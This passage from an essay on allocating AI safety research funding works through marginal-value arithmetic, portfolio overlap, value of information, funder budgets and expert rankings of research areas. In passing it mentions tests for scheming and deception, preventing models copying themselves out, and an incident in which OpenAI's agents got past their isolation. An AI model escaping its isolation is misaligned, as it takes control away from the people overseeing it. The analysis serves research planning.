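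These are good arguments for tracking few risks, but a company could still publish a list of the risks it rejected, with the criterion each one failed and the evidence that would change the company's mind. If OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it would reconsider persuasion once AI outperformed professional canvassers, the result from Hackenburg and colleagues would have forced a review fourteen months later.

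## Dividing safety research among risk categories

A company can keep its list of risks short and leave the rest to others, but funders and governments have to decide how much research each risk gets. Giving the most money to the risk at the top of a ranking, like the one from the 2026 Delphi survey, can be a mistake. If hundreds of people already work on the largest risk, one more may add very little, while the first person to study a smaller risk might solve a good part of it.

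The best way to divide safety research depends on how much harm one more unit of research in each category would avert, which economists call its marginal value. The size of the risk is only one factor in that value.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to estimate marginal value is to multiply three factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Importance | Harm averted for each 1% of the problem that researchers solve |
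| Tractability | Percentage of the problem they solve for each 1% increase in effort |
| Neglectedness | Percentage by which one more unit raises the total effort |

In the product, the percentages cancel and leave the harm averted by one more unit.

Suppose risk category A has an expected harm of 10 units and already gets 90 units of effort, while category B has an expected harm of 4 and gets 10. A unit of harm might be 1,000 deaths, and a unit of effort might be one researcher working for a year. Suppose also that 1% more effort solves another 1% of the problem in both categories. One more researcher raises the effort by 1.11% in A and by 10% in B, so the harm averted is

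A: 0.1 × 1 × 1.11 = 0.11

B: 0.04 × 1 × 10 = 0.40.

The new researcher averts 3.6 times as much harm in B, even though A is the larger risk.

This example assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves as much as going from 20 to 40. The tractability in the example is too high to hold as effort grows, because multiplying the effort by 2.7 would solve the whole problem. A lower value would shrink both results by the same factor, and B would still be the better choice.

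### The best split

If one planner controlled all 100 researchers, it would make sense to move people from A to B until the next one was worth the same in both:

10 / a = 4 / b, where a + b = 100.

This gives 71.4 researchers for A and 28.6 for B. The next researcher would then avert 0.14 units of harm in either category.

These shares are in exact proportion to the expected harms. Saeri and colleagues report that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to divide their effort this way. But the rule gives the best split here only because returns are logarithmic and both problems are equally tractable. Other assumptions lead to different answers:

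| Assumption | Best share for A | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equal tractability | 71% | 29% |
| Logarithmic returns, B three times as tractable | 45% | 55% |
| Harm averted grows with the square root of effort | 86% | 14% |
| Every researcher achieves as much as the last | 100% until A is solved | 0% until then |

The rule applies to everyone's combined effort, not to each funder's budget. Suppose a new funder can pay for 26 more researchers and cannot move the 100 who are already working. Sending all 26 to B brings the totals to 90 in A and 36 in B, which is the best split of the larger workforce. A funder that applied the rule only to its own budget would send about 19 of them to A, which already has too many, and would avert a fifth less harm.

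Returns may diminish more slowly for the worst risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) conclude in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that each extra "nine" of reliability stays very valuable. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Cutting the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes humanity's expected lifetime ten times as long, and cutting it to 1 in 10,000 multiplies that lifetime by ten again.

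Someone who counts only the next century would disagree, because the first improvement lowers the risk over 100 years from 63% to 10%, while the second lowers it from 10% to 1%. The argument also requires that nothing else is about to end civilisation. If another danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the second improvement less than doubles humanity's expected lifetime.

### Whether neglected problems are neglected for a reason

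Few people may work on a category of risk because others have already looked at it and found it very hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that neglectedness is a weak guide when other funders are well informed, fairly rational and share one's values, because they would already have moved their money to wherever it does the most good. Neglect is better evidence of an opportunity when something else explains it, such as a company that avoids studying a risk because the results could delay its product.

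*Against neglectedness* proposes measuring how fast returns diminish instead of assuming a curve. An analyst would compare the share of the problem solved to the amount spent at several points in a project's history. This could work for a problem like spam, where the analyst can count the messages that get through. It is much harder for loss of control, since nobody knows what 10% of a solution would look like.

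*Evaluation frameworks* points out that a funder ultimately wants to know the true marginal impact of its effort. The three factors are only a means to that end, so a good estimate of what a particular grant would achieve is more useful than a score for the grant's whole category.

### Why a priority list can pick the wrong projects

Funders often score projects one at a time, then fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this method conflicts with choosing the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated.

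Overlap alone can cause problems. Suppose cyberattacks and biological attacks each cause 5 units of harm. A tool that monitors how people use AI would avert 3 units of harm from each. A second project would avert all the harm from cyberattacks, and a third would do the same for biological attacks.

| Projects funded | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 6 |
| Cyber project | 5 |
| Biology project | 5 |
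| Monitoring tool and either other project | 8 |
| Cyber project and biology project | 10 |

The monitoring tool ranks first on a priority list and is the right choice for a funder that can afford only one project, but a funder that can afford two should leave it out. No single list is right for both budgets, so the funder has to compare portfolios (sets of projects) rather than rank projects individually.

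Safeguards that tend to fail together also avert less harm in combination than their separate chances of working suggest. Suppose three safeguards could each stop an attack that would cause 10 units of harm. Two of them have a 50% chance of working, but both depend on AI models writing down their reasoning honestly, so they work or fail together. The third has a 40% chance and works or fails independently of them. The first two together avert 5 units on average, no more than either does alone. One of them combined with the third averts 7, because there is a 70% chance that at least one works.

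Twenty projects can form over a million portfolios, too many for a funder to compare. The funder can instead consider how much each new project would add to those already funded, and whether it would fail for the same reason they would.

### Paying to find out what works

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first is certain to avert 3 units of harm. The second has a 20% chance of averting 10 units and otherwise averts none. The second averts 2 units on average, so the funder should choose the first.

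If the funder could find out in advance whether the long shot would work, it could fund it when the answer was yes and fall back on the safe project when the answer was no. The expected result would be

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4.

The information is therefore worth 1.4 units, nearly half as much as the safe project, even though it averts no harm by itself.

Real pilot studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a pilot gives a positive result for 80% of long shots that would work and 10% of those that would not. A funder who acts on the result averts 3.88 units on average, compared with 3 from the safe project, so the pilot is worth 0.88 units. If a worse pilot gave a positive result for 50% of long shots that would work and 40% of those that would not, a long shot with a positive result would avert only 2.4 units on average. The funder should then choose the safe project whatever the result, so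 the pilot would be worthless.

This is a useful test for research on AI risk. Measuring whether a model helps beginners make viruses is valuable if the result could change whether a company releases the model or what safeguards it builds. If the company would do the same thing either way, the study is worth doing only if it informs somebody else. Jackson and colleagues find that good ways to compare AI scenarios are lacking. Better ones could also be worth paying for, if funders are willing to move their money in response.

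### Research that serves several categories

Much safety research does not belong to any one risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it by what it does:

| Area of research | What it tries to do | Example of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Help systems withstand hazards | Attackers and unusual situations |
| Monitoring | Help people identify hazards | Malicious use and hidden abilities |
| Alignment | Make AI systems less hazardous | Dishonesty and power-seeking |
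| Systemic safety | Reduce risks from the wider system | Poor decision-making in institutions |

They connect these areas to the formula "risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability", in which the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. For AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

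One of their examples is anomaly detection, noticing when a system behaves strangely or meets something unfamiliar. It could help reveal both someone using an AI to design weapons and an AI that has found a way to cheat on its task, so a funder who considered only the weapons risk would undervalue it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to requiring every project to show which failure it prevents. Accidents often have several causes that feed back on one another, and a better safety culture may help with many of them without fixing any single one. The objection is reasonable, but accepting it makes weak projects harder to reject, since almost any research could claim some indirect benefit. A funder could instead ask applicants to explain how the benefit would come about, such as who would use the result and what they would do differently.

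An earlier proposal, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), covers 29 research directions. It sorts them by whether one or several people delegate work to one or several AI systems, and by whether the research helps people understand, instruct or control those systems. This draws attention to problems that a study of one user and one chatbot would miss, such as how several groups with different aims could share control of the same system. Critch and Krueger decline to rank the directions, so the proposal is more useful for finding directions to consider than for dividing a budget among them.

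### When research does harm as well as good

Critch and Krueger discuss possible side effects for each research direction. They include directions that could do harm, because excluding them would have left almost nothing to write about.

Reducing one risk can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques could make an AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that reliably follows instructions will also follow instructions from a terrorist. Whether this happens depends on the technique and on who can use it. The paper does not treat this danger as a sufficient reason to abandon alignment. It recommends seeking methods that prevent takeover without giving people fine control over an AI's behaviour, and adding a short assessment of possible misuse to technical papers.

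One research project in a funder's portfolio might avert 4 units of harm from loss of control but add 1 unit from misuse. Safeguards against misuse would then be worth more, because there would be more misuse to prevent. A funder who evaluated the research and the safeguards separately would miss this.

Safety research can also speed up AI in general. A method that makes AI agents more reliable makes them more useful, so companies may build powerful systems sooner. Suppose a project averts 3 units of harm directly but brings dangerous systems forward by a year, and losing that year of preparation adds 2 units of harm. The project averts 1 unit overall, so a project that averts 2 units without speeding anything up would be better. The added harm is much smaller if another laboratory would have made the same discovery a month later. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend judging research by whether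 it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, rather than by its effect on safety alone.

### Timing

A safeguard that takes four years to develop is little use against a danger that arrives in two. If there is a 40% chance that the danger will arrive before the safeguard is ready, and a late safeguard would do nothing, its expected value falls by 40%. Slow projects may therefore need to start first, even when another risk seems more urgent today.

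Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for building in safety early. They think the Internet is still much less secure because the designers of many early protocols did not plan for security. Researchers can also prepare tools that nobody wants yet but that people might adopt quickly in a crisis.

Waiting to do safety research also has advantages, because future researchers will know what the dangerous systems look like and early work may protect against a design that nobody builds. Starting early makes the most sense when the work takes a long time, applies to many possible designs, or prevents an irreversible decision.

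Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, is one such decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. When a closed model can first help with a biological attack, researchers may have less than a year to find a safeguard that users of an open model cannot easily remove.

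### Where the effort goes

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers published at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out how researchers divide their time. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, or from about 35 a year to about 1,290.

The mix of topics also changed. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, fell from 18% to 1%. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. A falling share is poor evidence that people have abandoned a topic, because the field grew so fast that interpretability still went from about 20 papers to more than 400, and even agent foundations probably did not shrink.

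Silva is mainly concerned with harms that safety research ignores. Only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, and none makes it a central topic. This is partly because each paper could belong to only one field and the definition of ethics included discrimination. Silva argues that this boundary between the fields is itself the problem, because it determines whose harm is treated as a catastrophe rather than as mere bias.

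The boundary of safety research also affects how neglected a risk appears. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that current and near-term effects on jobs and the environment feature much more prominently in ethics research than in safety research. A funder who counted only safety papers would conclude that hardly anyone studies unemployment caused by AI, because the count would leave out the many papers on it in ethics and economics.

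Money is growing even faster than papers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Their grants for AI safety add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These are the largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Some of its interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, training new researchers |
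| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Resilience to biological and cyber attacks, model safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Restricting AI, showing how to use it well |

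Many of these numbers are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Coefficient's billion is its budget for catastrophic risks, some of which may have little to do with AI. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

Coefficient is expected to provide more than half of the 2026 total, so smaller funders have to consider how it will respond to their grants. If a small funder gives $5 million to a neglected topic and Coefficient gives it $5 million less as a result, the small funder has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient does with that money instead.

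Neither the papers nor the grants show how much effort each risk gets. A robustness paper may help against hackers, accidents or both. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI and 7% to biological risks, but it does not divide the AI money between misuse and loss of control. An analyst applying the formula to these categories has to guess the neglectedness factor, which ought to be the easiest of the three to measure.

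### What experts recommend

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked experts to rate 105 areas of technical research. The 53 people who took part rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5. The first was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score. These are the five areas with the highest scores and three that experts considered important but hard:

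| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
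| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Controlling access to models and their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Securing the software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

The promise score has no separate factor for neglectedness, but the question about an *extra* $10 million partly covers it. The score still does not measure marginal value, because it compresses differences that may be enormous, as the cells of a risk matrix do. Someone who strongly agrees that an area matters gives it a 5, whether solving it would avert a thousand deaths or a billion.

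Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, and they describe their results as directional. The experts may also have favoured the areas they work in.

The list's general pattern is more convincing than its order. Tests and monitoring dominate the top, and the areas on which experts agreed most were also about evaluation. This may be because a good test can improve many later decisions, or because it is easier to imagine spending $10 million on a test than on a new theory.

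One respondent worried that the top-ranked area could also speed up AI development, since a company that can predict what larger models will do can also plan better ones. The respondent suggested paying independent researchers and universities to do the work with the most advanced models.

The survey's short time horizon puts security research at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues think areas such as access control need coordinated programmes that cost more than $10 million and last two to five years. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents got past their isolation, is a reason not to dismiss such work just because it scored badly as a use of a small grant.

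Casper and colleagues take a different approach. Their report came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists priorities within each of seven policy areas, instead of scoring research topics against each other:

| Policy area | One of its priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Patching software flaws faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much AI really helps attackers |
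| Child safety | Removing the ability to make sexual images from models |
| Mental health and consumers | Trials of psychological effects, with gradual release |
| AI agents in the economy | Protecting agents from hidden instructions |
| Open-weight models | Safeguards that survive retraining |
| Loss of control | Tests that work when a model knows someone is testing it |

The previous year's report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had similar participants from 11 countries. It divided research into assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. Because incidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them, the 2026 version adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for the attacks and failures that still occur.

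The report also gives an example of a serious harm for which more research may have a low marginal value. It considers the science of protecting children from AI-generated sexual abuse material comparatively mature. The main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards, so additional funding may do more good if it goes to adoption. Casper and colleagues say the same about AI incidents more broadly, since developers could have prevented many of them with existing methods.

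### How practice differs from the advice

The clearest difference is in how researchers gather evidence. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which researchers can usually compute without observing users. Casper and colleagues want more studies of people, including uplift studies and trials of effects on mental health. Such studies are slow and expensive. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, ran for eight weeks, and a researcher who needs publications can run a benchmark in much less time.

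It is harder to tell whether research on dangerous capabilities is neglected. O'Brien and colleagues consider tests for these capabilities underfunded. Few conference papers cover the subject, but they are a poor measure of the work because much of it happens at AI companies, government institutes and small nonprofits. Some results on biological weapons are also too sensitive to publish.

Resilience seems to be getting more attention. The OpenAI Foundation, which made no AI safety grants in 2025, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience. According to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November, so outsiders could not check how it had divided the money.

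Both sets of recommendations leave out some of the risks that worried the Delphi panel. O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance and social research, and Casper and colleagues excluded research on AI policy. Technical research can do only so much about a race between companies or the concentration of power, which are two of the panel's five most severe risks. A funder that used these reports to divide its whole budget might therefore give almost nothing to either risk, without having decided that they were less important.

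### Objections to calculating the split

The most obvious objection is that tractability is a guess. In the example with A and B, the next researcher does more good in B as long as B is at least 28% as tractable as A. A funder can therefore choose B without knowing whether it is half or twice as tractable as A, but needs to find out more if B might be only a tenth as tractable.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are related, as it did with the misuse formula. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be large and hard, with an importance of 16 and a tractability of 0.2, or small and easy, with an importance of 4 and a tractability of 1. The averages, 10 and 0.6, multiply to 6. But the product is 3.2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the average product is only 3.6. The large problems may well be the hard ones, in which case multiplying averages would be too optimistic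 about them.

Researchers are also not interchangeable. A skilled interpretability researcher might achieve five times as much in A as a newcomer would, averting 0.55 units of harm. If they were no better than a newcomer in B, moving there would reduce their contribution to 0.40. Money and students are easier to redirect, but funders still need someone to hire. Several of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents said that the main obstacle to testing dangerous capabilities was a lack of funding for top talent.

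The third objection is that nobody knows enough to optimise. Experts disagree about which scenarios are possible and how likely they are, and a funder who puts nearly everything into its best guess may be badly wrong. Suppose the expected harms are either 10 for A and 4 for B or the other way round, and the funder cannot tell which. Splitting the effort 71 to 29 in favour of A is the best choice in the first case but a serious mistake in the second. An even split is not the best choice in either case, but with logarithmic returns it loses only about a quarter as much as that mistake.

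This is a good argument for diversification, but it conflicts with optimisation less than it seems to. A funder who considers the two cases equally likely would calculate an average harm of 7 for each category and so would also choose the even split. The two approaches differ more when the funder cannot assign probabilities, or when returns diminish so slowly that the formula allocates almost the whole budget to one risk.

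Research can also be spread across too many risks. If a team needs at least 10 researchers to achieve anything, dividing 100 researchers among the 24 risks in the Delphi survey would leave about four on each, too few for any team to succeed. It would be better to fund ten teams properly, favouring work that helps with several risks, and pay for a few cheap studies of the remaining risks.
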